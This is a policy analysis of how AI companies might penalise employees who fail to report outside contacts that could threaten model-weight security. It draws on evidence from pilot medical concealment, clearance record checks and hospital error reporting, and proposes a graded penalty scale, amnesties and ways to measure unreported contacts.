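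Trang and Brendel's finding that severity correlated most strongly with malicious behaviour is only weak evidence against this. They classed just one study as fully malicious and had to combine it with studies of partly malicious behaviour, such as unauthorised access to computer systems. The studies surveyed staff who might be tempted to misuse a computer, so they provide little evidence about people working for an intelligence service.

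The threat of dismissal is more likely to work before someone has been recruited. After two dinners and no payments, the same employee might still have put r at $50,000, and a 3% chance of detection could have been enough to make her report the man who later paid her.

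## When penalties lead people to conceal

If a company dismisses people for hiding contacts, it might receive more reports, or its staff might hide their contacts more carefully. Nobody appears to have studied which happens at AI companies. The closest evidence comes from pilots, people with security clearances and hospital staff, who also have to report things that could damage their careers.

Most of the research is about people who fear the consequences of an honest report. There is little direct evidence of how often people stay silent because they missed a deadline and fear the penalty for reporting late.

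### Pilots who avoid doctors

American pilots must meet medical standards to fly. A pilot who reports a new condition may lose their medical certificate, temporarily or for good, and often has to pay for the medical evaluation that follows, as Hoffman, Bjerke and Tvaryanas explain in *Breaking the Pilot Healthcare Barrier* (2022).

Many pilots respond by staying away from doctors. In *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, Hoffman, Patel and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 3,765 US pilots and 1,405 Canadian pilots. About 56% of the American pilots and 55% of the Canadians had at some point avoided health care because they feared losing their flying status. In the American survey, 45.7% had also sought informal medical care, according to Fox News' *Pilots find it difficult to reach out for health treatment*.

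Fewer pilots admitted to lying or withholding information than to avoiding a doctor. Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* (2023), which apparently describes the same American survey, reports that 26.8% had misrepresented or withheld information on a health questionnaire and 7% had hidden a prescription. Avoidance also matters for a contact-reporting rule, because under the DCSA test a friendship becomes reportable only once the employee knows the other person's name and nationality. A nervous engineer could avoid having to report a new friend by not asking where the friend is from.

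Pilots with more to lose were more likely to have avoided health care. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 72% of 264 military pilots had done so, compared with 66% of civilian pilots who were paid to fly and 44% of those who weren't. Fear for their careers would fit this pattern, but the researchers also suggested other explanations, including the greater share of young pilots in the military.

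These percentages may be too high for pilots as a whole. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and Air Force clinics, and pilots with a grievance about the medical system may have been more likely to answer. A Norwegian study invited about 9,000 people who had applied for aviation medical certificates, but fewer than one in five replied. Werfelman's *Aeromedical Confessions* (2022) reports that 12% of the pilots and air traffic controllers who replied admitted to understating a medical condition. Half of the established pilots said they knew a colleague who had done so. The two figures are compatible, since many pilots may know the same colleague, but people may also be more willing to report other people's concealment than their own.

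Concealment of this kind can kill people. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that pilots' unreported health problems were related to at least 5% of fatal accidents in US general aviation (mostly private flying) in 2015.

A French survey came closest to measuring what a promise of protection would change. Of 1,220 airline pilots, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate, according to *Mental health of airline pilots in France*. 54% said they would be willing to report under a procedure that guaranteed no effect on their careers. The published figures don't include how many would have reported without the guarantee, so they don't show how much difference it would make. Nearly half did not say they would report even with the guarantee. An employer that controls access to something dangerous cannot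 honestly promise that a report will never affect someone's career.

### What record checks found

In the early 2010s, the US Army ran automated record checks on 3,370 service members, civilian employees and contractors. The checks found unreported adverse information about 731 of them, or 21.7%. The Army opened 176 reinvestigations. It judged that 99 people had serious problems, such as drug abuse, domestic abuse or financial trouble. It revoked the clearances of 55 and suspended the access of the other 44.

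The one-in-five figure depends heavily on what counts as adverse information. The same system, which searches more than 40 government and commercial databases, had flagged far fewer people in earlier tests (Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler, 2013, *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security*). It initially flagged 9.3% of one group of Air Force personnel. Many adjudicators complained that too many of the issues were minor, and a change to the financial thresholds cut the figure to roughly 5%. A later test flagged 3% of 12,710 people. In the Army test, the 99 serious cases were also about 3% of everyone checked.

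Those 99 people had an obvious reason to keep quiet, because all of them lost their access, at least temporarily, when the truth came out. Many of the other 632 may have forgotten, or may not have thought an overdue bill was the Army's business. The test measured what was missing from the record but couldn't explain why. It also found only problems that leave a record, which an engineer's dinners with an investor usually don't.

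The government now checks most clearance holders' records continuously, and it keeps finding unreported problems. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) tracks alerts about matters that no one had reported. A job-board blog post, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, puts these at about 1.13 per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. Fear probably doesn't explain all of them, because hiding an arrest from a system that searches arrest records makes little sense. Some people may stay silent because a report seems pointless. Lawyers writing for ClearanceJobs mention clearance holders who ask why they should report something the government already knows.

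### Fear of a penalty that hardly exists

Clearance holders also worry that seeing a therapist could lose them their clearance. DCSA, the agency that decides most of their cases, reviewed nearly 100,000 cases going back to 2012 and found nobody who had lost or been refused a clearance simply for seeking mental-health care, according to Military Times' *Mental health doesn't cost troops security clearances, data shows* (2023). The agency's chief psychologist for adjudications called the fear "a pervasive myth".

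The myth still persists. FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process* describes a study based on interviews with 16 current and former clearance holders and a survey of 300 people considering cleared jobs. The study found continuing stigma and misinformation, despite the government's efforts to remove them. A company could have the same problem. If its engineers believed it punished people for prompt reports, they would act as if it did, even if it never had.

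The word "simply" in the agency's finding also leaves room for doubt. A clearance holder may accept that reporting therapy is safe but still worry about what the therapist will diagnose. Similarly, an engineer may believe that reporting friendships is harmless but worry about how the security team will judge a particular friendship.

Fear of losing a clearance may not be the main obstacle to treatment, however. Defense One (2022) cites surveys showing that only 3.5% of employees, including those without clearances, use their employer's assistance programme each year.

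### Colleagues who say nothing

In *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019), Defense Department researchers Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues checked whether events that should have led to a security report, including arrests, criminal investigations and positive drug tests, had a matching entry in the department's security records. Between 65% and 99% had none, depending on the type of event and how strictly the researchers matched the records.

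Those figures are poor evidence that people hide their own misconduct. Between 91% and 98% of positive drug tests were missing from the security records, but the laboratory sends every positive result straight to the person's commander, so the person who failed the test could not have hidden it. The commander, or someone else in the chain, didn't pass the result on. Nearly everyone in the study was in the military, so it provides little evidence about civilian contractors.

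Severe penalties may discourage supervisors from reporting employees, because supervisors can be reluctant to ruin someone's career over something that seems minor. Uncertainty about the rules can also prevent reporting. In August 2013 a defence contractor noticed that one of its employees, Aaron Alexis, was behaving erratically. It temporarily removed his access but did not report him, apparently in part because it didn't realise that such behaviour was reportable. The following month he killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard.

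Experts interviewed for a study by PERSEREC (2019), the Defense Department's personnel-security research centre, recommended clearer policy, training built on realistic scenarios and better relations between supervisors and security managers. But some also thought that people who failed to report faced too few consequences, and that this might be part of the reason commanders ignored the rule.

Some employers require staff to disclose workplace romances. Compliance with these rules should be a useful comparison, but there seems to be no good survey of it. Surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, suggest that most people who date a colleague don't tell their employer, but most also say their employer has no rule requiring it.

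### How aviation protects people who report

The same pilots who hide illnesses report their flying mistakes in large numbers to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' certificates.

The system was a response to a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, began receiving the reports in 1976.

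A pilot, controller or mechanic fills out a form with their name, contact details and an account of what happened. NASA's analysts read it and may call the person with questions. They then remove the identifying details from the report. They stamp the part of the form with the person's name with the date and send it back as proof of filing. NASA keeps the anonymous account in a public database and uses it to warn airlines and airports of hazards.

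FAA regulations forbid the agency to use the report itself as evidence against the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it. But it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if they meet these conditions:

- They filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.
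- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that they lacked the qualifications or competence to do the job.
- The FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

When someone reports a crime or an accident, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the person's name attached.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but it is hard to tell how many are due to the immunity. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, so filing a report is an easy way to guard against a penalty. The promise of leniency would be a much weaker incentive if pilots did not risk being caught. The reports also don't show what share of mistakes pilots keep to themselves. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and collision-warning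 equipment also contributed.

A company could copy several features of the scheme, particularly a deadline that starts when the person realises there is something to report, but anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can fix a confusing chart without knowing who misread it, but a security team needs to know which engineer the investor has been taking to dinner. The company would have to promise not to punish her even though it knows her name, which is harder to believe than the same promise from an agency that gives the name back.

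### Reporting errors in hospitals

Hospitals have spent decades trying to persuade staff to report mistakes without fear of blame. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, studied drug errors on eight hospital wards. She found higher recorded error rates on wards with more approachable nurse managers, although she had expected the best-run teams to make the fewest errors. She attributed this to nurses on those wards being more willing to admit and discuss their mistakes. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, independently described the same wards as more open.

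Edmondson's finding is a useful warning against judging a reporting rule by whether reports go down. But eight wards are a small sample, and she didn't change how any of them treated mistakes. Good managers may differ from bad ones in many ways besides how they punish people.

Attempts to increase reporting have had disappointing results. A 2012 Cochrane review looked for rigorous studies of ways to increase incident reporting in health care but included only four, from which the reviewers could not draw firm conclusions. Many hospital efforts also combine a promise not to blame staff with simpler forms, training and feedback, which makes the effect of the promise hard to isolate.

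Since 2004, Danish hospital staff have had a legal duty to report certain harmful incidents, and the law forbids employers and regulators from disciplining them for reporting. If the authorities learn of negligence through a patient's complaint, they can still act on it. Staff filed thousands of reports in the first year and many more later, although the law also came to cover more kinds of incidents and workplaces.

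People also fail to report for reasons other than fear. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that hospital staff had failed to report about 86% of the incidents in which Medicare patients were harmed, most commonly because they didn't think they had to. A clearer list of what to report might have helped these staff, whereas an amnesty wouldn't have.

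### The case for keeping the penalty

Defenders of strict enforcement can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the conclusion that penalties lead people to conceal contacts. Most of the people in these studies feared what would happen if they told the truth, whereas a penalty for non-reporting applies only if they fail to report.

| Person | What an honest report may cost | What hiding it may cost |
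|---|---|---|
| Pilot with depression | The medical certificate, at least for a time | The certificate, and prosecution for a false statement |
| Clearance holder in debt | A review of the clearance | A second security concern on top of the debt |
| Pilot who strays from an assigned altitude | Usually no fine or suspension | A fine or suspension |
| Engineer under the model clause | Perhaps access to the weights | Discipline or dismissal |

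A pilot with depression already faces a severe penalty for lying and may lie anyway, because the consequences of honesty are so serious. Abolishing the penalty would make lying less risky without making honesty more attractive. The better remedy is to make the consequences of honesty less severe. In 2010 the FAA began allowing some pilots to fly while taking certain antidepressants. For six months it also promised not to take civil action against those who admitted that they had hidden their treatment, but it kept its rule against false answers.

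This argument is sound, but it helps an AI company only if employees lose little by reporting honestly. If the company says it has no objection to friendships but removes an engineer from her project when she reports one, she will see that as much like a pilot losing a medical certificate. The surveys of pilots are then quite a good guide to how her colleagues will behave.

Protecting people who report can also excuse some who should not have access. Suppose the engineer spends the summer telling the investor about unpublished training methods. In September she notices that a colleague is suspicious, so she reports the friendship but not what she disclosed. A blanket promise of immunity would protect her, and people with the most to hide would benefit most from such a promise. Nobody would have wanted the Army to leave the people in all 99 of its serious cases in place because they had been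 honest.

The aviation scheme deals with this by excluding crimes, deliberate violations and incompetence. A company could likewise forgive the late report but not the leak, and keep its right to remove access whatever the employee reports. But each exception makes the promise less attractive, and fewer employees will come forward if they could still lose access, which is one of the things they are most likely to fear. The company has to accept losing some reports, because it can't let someone it has good reason to distrust keep access to the weights.

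The hardest objection to answer is that low reporting under a penalty doesn't show that reporting would be higher without one. Hospital staff missed most harmful incidents even where managers encouraged reporting, and few employees use assistance programmes even when their jobs are not at risk. Around the time of the Army test, the Defense Department was receiving about 45,000 reports a year about security problems among its cleared personnel, and most came from information those people had disclosed themselves, although they could lose their clearances. Some may have done so because they expected investigators to find out anyway, which is how a penalty is supposed to work.

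To settle the question, researchers would need to compare similar people under the same reporting rule, some facing a penalty for silence and others not. None of these studies did that. In the National Institutes of Health cases, scientists were punished for failing to disclose foreign support, but the published totals count the scientists investigated and don't show whether the penalties changed how much people disclosed. Hoffman, Bjerke and Tvaryanas called in 2022 for trials of ways to encourage pilots to seek care while keeping flying safe. The FAA has designed a survey on how pilots decide whether to disclose a health condition, which should help explain their reasons but won't test the effect of changing the penalty.

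Until someone runs such a comparison, the evidence is strong enough to justify care in how a company responds to honest reports, but too weak to justify dropping penalties altogether. A penalty for a knowingly false answer is the least likely to cause concealment, because an employee can always avoid it by telling the truth when asked. Automatic dismissal for a late report is much more likely to cause it, because the engineer who truthfully ticks "yes" on 1 July would lose her job for doing so.

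## Setting penalties and checking whether contacts go unreported

The engineer who missed her deadline in June will tick "yes" in July only if she expects to fare better by being honest than by staying silent. The company has limited control over what happens to her if she stays silent, but it can grade its penalties by fault and punish people who come forward much less severely than those it catches. The following scale is a suggestion, and a company would need to adapt it to its own contracts and equity plan.

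| What the employee did | Normal response | Main argument for a harsher one | Main argument for a milder one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | No discipline | The contact itself may show bad judgement, such as accepting a free holiday | A small reward might bring in more reports |
| Reported late, but before the company asked | A reminder, and a warning only for repeated lateness | If lateness costs nothing, people will ignore the deadline | Even a reminder may put off someone who is nervous |
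| Carelessly left out a contact that the company then found | A written warning | Liars will say they forgot | A reminder would do as much for someone who meant to comply |
| Knowingly gave a false answer | Dismissal, unless they correct the answer before the company asks | The company should also cancel vested options, because it relied on the answer | People lie about affairs and debts out of shame, without being disloyal |
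| Hid a contact and passed on confidential information | Dismissal for cause and a report to the FBI | Losing a job is a small penalty for someone on a foreign government's payroll, so the company should also sue | Someone acting under blackmail may help to limit the damage in return for leniency |

An employee who knowingly failed to report a contact, but was never asked about it, deserves a penalty between a warning and dismissal. The company can give her less new equity the following year. New grants are usually at the company's discretion, so this would take back nothing she had earned.

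If the evidence doesn't settle whether someone forgot or lied, the company should assume they forgot. Some liars will get only a warning, but the company will know about the contact and can still restrict their access if it is worried.

### Amnesties and grace periods

When a contact-reporting rule starts, many employees will already have contacts that it covers, and some will have given false answers on older conflict-of-interest forms. They probably won't report a contact if doing so would expose an old lie. The company could start with a 90-day amnesty, much as BP gave its senior managers three months to declare past relationships. During that time it would discipline nobody for an earlier failure to report or false answer. The amnesty shouldn't cover leaks or bribes, and the company shouldn't promise that everyone will keep their access.

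The amnesty should cover only contacts from the past year, because people asked about the past decade will mostly guess. Even then, the security team may struggle to keep up. If 3,000 employees report two contacts each, and each contact takes 20 minutes to assess, the team has 2,000 hours of work, about a year for one person. A large company should start with the people who have access to model weights and extend the rule to others over several months.

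Some employees will resent an amnesty that forgives colleagues who lied. Others may ignore the next deadline and wait for another amnesty. The company can discourage such waiting by announcing that there will be only one amnesty and by asking everyone the direct question soon after it ends.

A grace period helps people who miss a deadline later on. For 30 days after the deadline, the company could treat a late report exactly like a prompt one. This effectively extends the deadline from five business days to about five weeks. Some employees will take the extra time, and the company will hear about those contacts later than it would like. But it would otherwise never hear about some of them, because people who don't expect to be caught come forward only if the consequences for them are very small. The same is true of someone who is 300 days late, so the company should stay lenient after the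 grace period ends.

The model clause gives credit to employees who report a contact "before the company finds out", but they can't rely on that promise because they can't know whether the company has already found out. "Before the company asks you about the contact" would be better, because employees would know whether they had been asked. The new wording would also give credit to people who come forward only because they hear that a colleague has talked, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a promise employees can rely on.

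### Who hears the report and who decides the penalty

An engineer will find it easier to report an affair to someone who can't discipline her. Pilots send their safety reports to NASA instead of the FAA partly for this reason. A company could appoint a reporting officer to receive reports and assess the threat, and have a small panel from human resources and the legal department decide penalties. The officer would refer a voluntary report to the panel only if it revealed a leak or a crime, or if the person had repeatedly reported late. The form should list these exceptions at the top, so that employees read them before they write anything.

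This separation is weaker than in aviation, because the officer and the panel ultimately work for the same chief executive. A start-up with one security manager may not be able to separate the roles even this much, but it could pay an outside law firm to take the reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers tell regulators whether they have confidential channels for employees who believe someone is targeting them. It doesn't discuss who should decide on discipline.

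Executives should face the same scale of penalties as other staff. A director should receive their reports, and independent directors should decide the penalty. For star researchers, the panel can work from a summary that gives the person's level of access but not their name. Most colleagues will guess who a very famous researcher is, but the panel will at least have to write down its reasons as though it didn't know.

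Losing unvested equity also hurts a chief executive as rich as Jensen Huang far less than it hurts an engineer. Boards can reduce this difference by negotiating a right to recover an executive's past bonuses after a knowingly false answer. It would also help if the company told staff once a year how many breaches it found at each level of seniority and what it did about them, provided there are enough cases that no one can be identified.

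### A forgotten acquaintance

In March an engineer with access to model weights meets the founder of a South Korean start-up at a conference. They have lunch twice, talk about the engineer's divorce and exchange a few messages until late April. The contact meets the DCSA test, but the engineer doesn't report it, and in July he ticks "no". In October a colleague mentions the lunches. When the security team asks him, he searches his phone, finds the messages and hands them over.

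His July answer was false, but nothing suggests that he knew it was. The scale prescribes a written warning for a careless omission like this. He could reasonably say that a reminder would be enough, because the friendship was slight and ended months before anyone asked. The company could answer that he works with its most sensitive files and was asked directly. A warning that lapses after a year would be a fair compromise.

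The messages could also have counted against him. If the founder had invited him to dinner the day before he filled in the form, it would have been hard to believe he had forgotten the man, and the company would have had to consider dismissal.

### A hidden romance

A married researcher has spent eight months seeing a woman he met on a dating app. She is a foreign national who works for her country's trade office. He has twice ticked "no" when asked whether he had contacts to report. As far as anyone can tell, he has told her nothing confidential.

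If a colleague reveals the affair in September and the company then asks him about it, the scale points to dismissal for knowingly giving false answers. The argument for mercy is strong, because he was hiding the affair from his wife and probably gave little thought to security. But a foreign service could threaten to expose the affair, and he has already shown that he will lie to his employer to protect it. Dismissal seems right if he worked with the weights, but a final warning and a job away from the models would be defensible if his access was always limited.

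Suppose instead that he comes forward in August, before anyone asks. The company should then treat this as a late report and keep him, even though he lied twice. Otherwise, anyone who has given one false answer has a strong reason to repeat it every six months.

The company may still suspend his access while it checks who the woman is, but the length of the suspension matters. Suppose that, like the engineer in the earlier example, he values his access at $1 million and faces an expected cost of $42,000 from staying silent. Spread over four years, that access is worth about $21,000 a month. A one-month suspension costs him about half as much as silence, but a six-month suspension costs $125,000, about three times as much. If employees expect checks to take six months, people in his position will do better to say nothing. The company should therefore have enough investigators to finish most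 checks within a few weeks.

### A denied consultancy

A consulting firm contacts a researcher on LinkedIn and offers her $500 an hour to talk about AI hardware. Over five months she spends 24 hours on calls and earns $12,000. In January she signs a certification that she has no outside paid work and no unreported contacts. In March the FBI warns the company that the firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service.

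Such offers are common enough that a company should expect them. DCSA (2026) reports that 21% of the collection attempts that US defence contractors reported exploited experts, for example through paid consultations. In November the FBI shut down 13 suspected Chinese spy websites, and investigators found more than 100 others, according to International Business Times' *FBI Shut Down 13 Suspected Chinese Spy Websites* (2026). The people behind the network used LinkedIn, fake identities and realistic job offers.

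The researcher's lie is much easier to prove than the lie about the affair, because the payments have dates and amounts and she could not have forgotten 24 hours of paid work. The scale therefore calls for at least dismissal. If she discussed only published research, the false answer is the worst thing she did, and dismissal is enough. If she described unreleased chip designs, the company should dismiss her for cause and tell the FBI what she disclosed.

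She may have believed the firm was genuine, since real consulting firms also pay experts for phone calls. That is a good reason not to treat her as a spy, but it doesn't excuse the false certification, because the company had also asked about ordinary paid work.

The company urgently needs to know what she said on the calls, and she is the only person likely to tell it. It could offer to let her keep her vested options, worth $180,000 in the earlier example, in return for a full account. The information could be worth far more than the options, though some colleagues will object that the deal rewards a liar. The company must not offer to hide the matter from the FBI, because making that offer could be a crime.

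### Why the number of reports misleads

The number of reports is hard to interpret, though managers will probably look at it first once the scale is in force. The US government's experience shows why. According to IANS, suspicious-contact reports to DCSA fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000 in fiscal 2025, while the incidents the agency identified rose from just over 2,700 to about 2,900. Incidents identified per 100 reports therefore rose from about 8 to about 13.

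Contractors may have stopped sending in trivial reports, which would be good, but a much worse explanation fits the figures equally well. Suppose, for simplicity, that DCSA learns of every incident from a report.

| | Foreign attempts, earlier period | Share reported | Foreign attempts, later period | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting improved | 3,600 | 75% | 3,600 | 81% |
| Reporting got worse | 3,600 | 75% | 5,800 | 50% |

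Both explanations are consistent with DCSA identifying about 2,700 incidents and then about 2,900. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how many attempts foreign entities made.

The longer trend is also hard to interpret. The agency counted 6,026 reports in fiscal 2018, but according to DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, it included a report only if there was at least an even chance that someone had sought unauthorised access or tried to compromise an employee. By fiscal 2021 the number was nearly 24,000, according to HSToday. Much of that growth may come from a broader definition. The latest figure is also close to the one for 2021, so the year with 32,000 reports may have been the unusual one.

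Even DCSA's officials have given different totals for serious incidents. The agency's director said that 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 reports were serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Another official put the number of credible reports at 4,000 or 5,000 out of 30,000 a year, according to Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*. Because officials' counts can differ by a thousand or more, a rise of about 200 means very little.

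The number of incidents may also depend on how much DCSA's staff have time to examine. They carried out just over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, the US government's audit office, although the agency oversees about 13,000 facilities.

The number of contacts reported at an AI company will rise when it hires more people, sends more of them to conferences or reminds them of the rule. It will fall when employees learn to leave out trivial contacts or become afraid to report.

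### Measuring delay and finding unreported contacts

The time between a contact becoming reportable and the employee reporting it is more informative, because a contact reported after six months may already have done its damage. But the average delay can also fall because late reporters stop reporting. Suppose 30 employees report after four days and another 10 after 60 days, for an average of 18 days. If a stricter rule scares the 10 late reporters out of reporting at all, the average falls to four days, and the rule appears to work even though 10 contacts now go unreported.

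The company should therefore count late voluntary reports separately. In a firm with thousands of employees, some people will always miss the deadline, so managers should worry if late reports suddenly stop. An amnesty raises the average delay just as reporting improves, because it brings in reports of old contacts. Comparing only contacts that began in the same six months avoids most of this distortion.

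The best measure starts with contacts the company discovers without the employee's help, for instance from a colleague, an FBI warning or another person the same investor approached. For each one, the security team checks whether the deadline had passed and whether the employee had already reported the contact. The share that employees had reported estimates how well the rule works.

It also gives a rough idea of how many contacts exist. If employees reported 200 contacts in a year, including 40% of the ones the company found independently, the total is about 200 ÷ 0.4, or 500. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

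The estimate will usually be too optimistic. An engineer who hides a friendship from the security team probably hides it from colleagues too, so the company is less likely to find it. The company also has to keep looking in the same ways. If it starts searching travel records in the month when it tightens the penalty, it may find a different kind of contact, and it can't fairly compare the periods before and after the change.

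### Too few cases to be sure

Suppose a company independently discovers 20 contacts in the year before it introduces stricter penalties and 20 in the year after.

| | Contacts found | Already reported | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stricter rule | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| After the stricter rule | 20 | 5 | 25% | 11% to 47% |

The measured reporting rate has fallen by 15 percentage points, but the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a fall of 40 points to a rise of 13.

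Employees reported 13 of the 40 contacts in all. If the stricter rule made no difference and chance alone divided those contacts into two groups of 20, the groups would differ by three or more reported contacts about half the time. Even a drop from eight reported contacts to two would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 40% to 25%, the company would need about 150 independently discovered contacts before the change and another 150 after it. At 20 a year, collecting each set would take more than seven years. By then the company's staff and models would have changed, and probably the rule too.

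If managers started with no view about either rate, the figures would make it about five to one that the true rate had fallen, so they shouldn't conclude that the stricter rule is harmless. The rule may not have caused the fall, since a frightening news story about spies could also have done so. But if late voluntary reports have stopped too, the company has good reason to restore the milder penalty for lateness, a change that is easy to make and to reverse.

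Several companies could get a clearer answer by combining their counts. Eight labs with 20 cases a year each would have 160 together, and they would need to share only totals, not names. If half of them introduced stricter penalties a year before the others, analysts could also separate the effect of the penalties from that of the news.

A regulator might collect the figures. Delaney and colleagues suggest that AI developers report security violations to regulators, even without proof of malicious intent, along with the number of people their insider-risk teams flag, as far as employment and privacy law allows. They recommend submitting this information confidentially, because a malicious insider could learn from it. Their proposal doesn't specifically cover unreported contacts, and the labs would have to agree on what counts as one, or they would repeat DCSA's problem with changing definitions.

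A company can also test reporting with fake approaches, much as many employers send staff fake phishing e-mails to see who clicks. A security team could write to 150 employees as an invented consulting firm, count how many report the approach within five business days, and repeat the test with another 150 after changing the penalties. The team would know exactly how many approaches it had made, which it never knows with real ones. The company should tell staff in advance that it runs these tests and shouldn't punish anyone for failing one.

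These tests measure only how people respond to a stranger's message when they have nothing to hide. An employee who promptly reports the invented firm might still conceal an affair. The company could hire an actor to befriend or flirt with its engineers, but the loss of trust when they found out would probably discourage reporting more than any penalty would.
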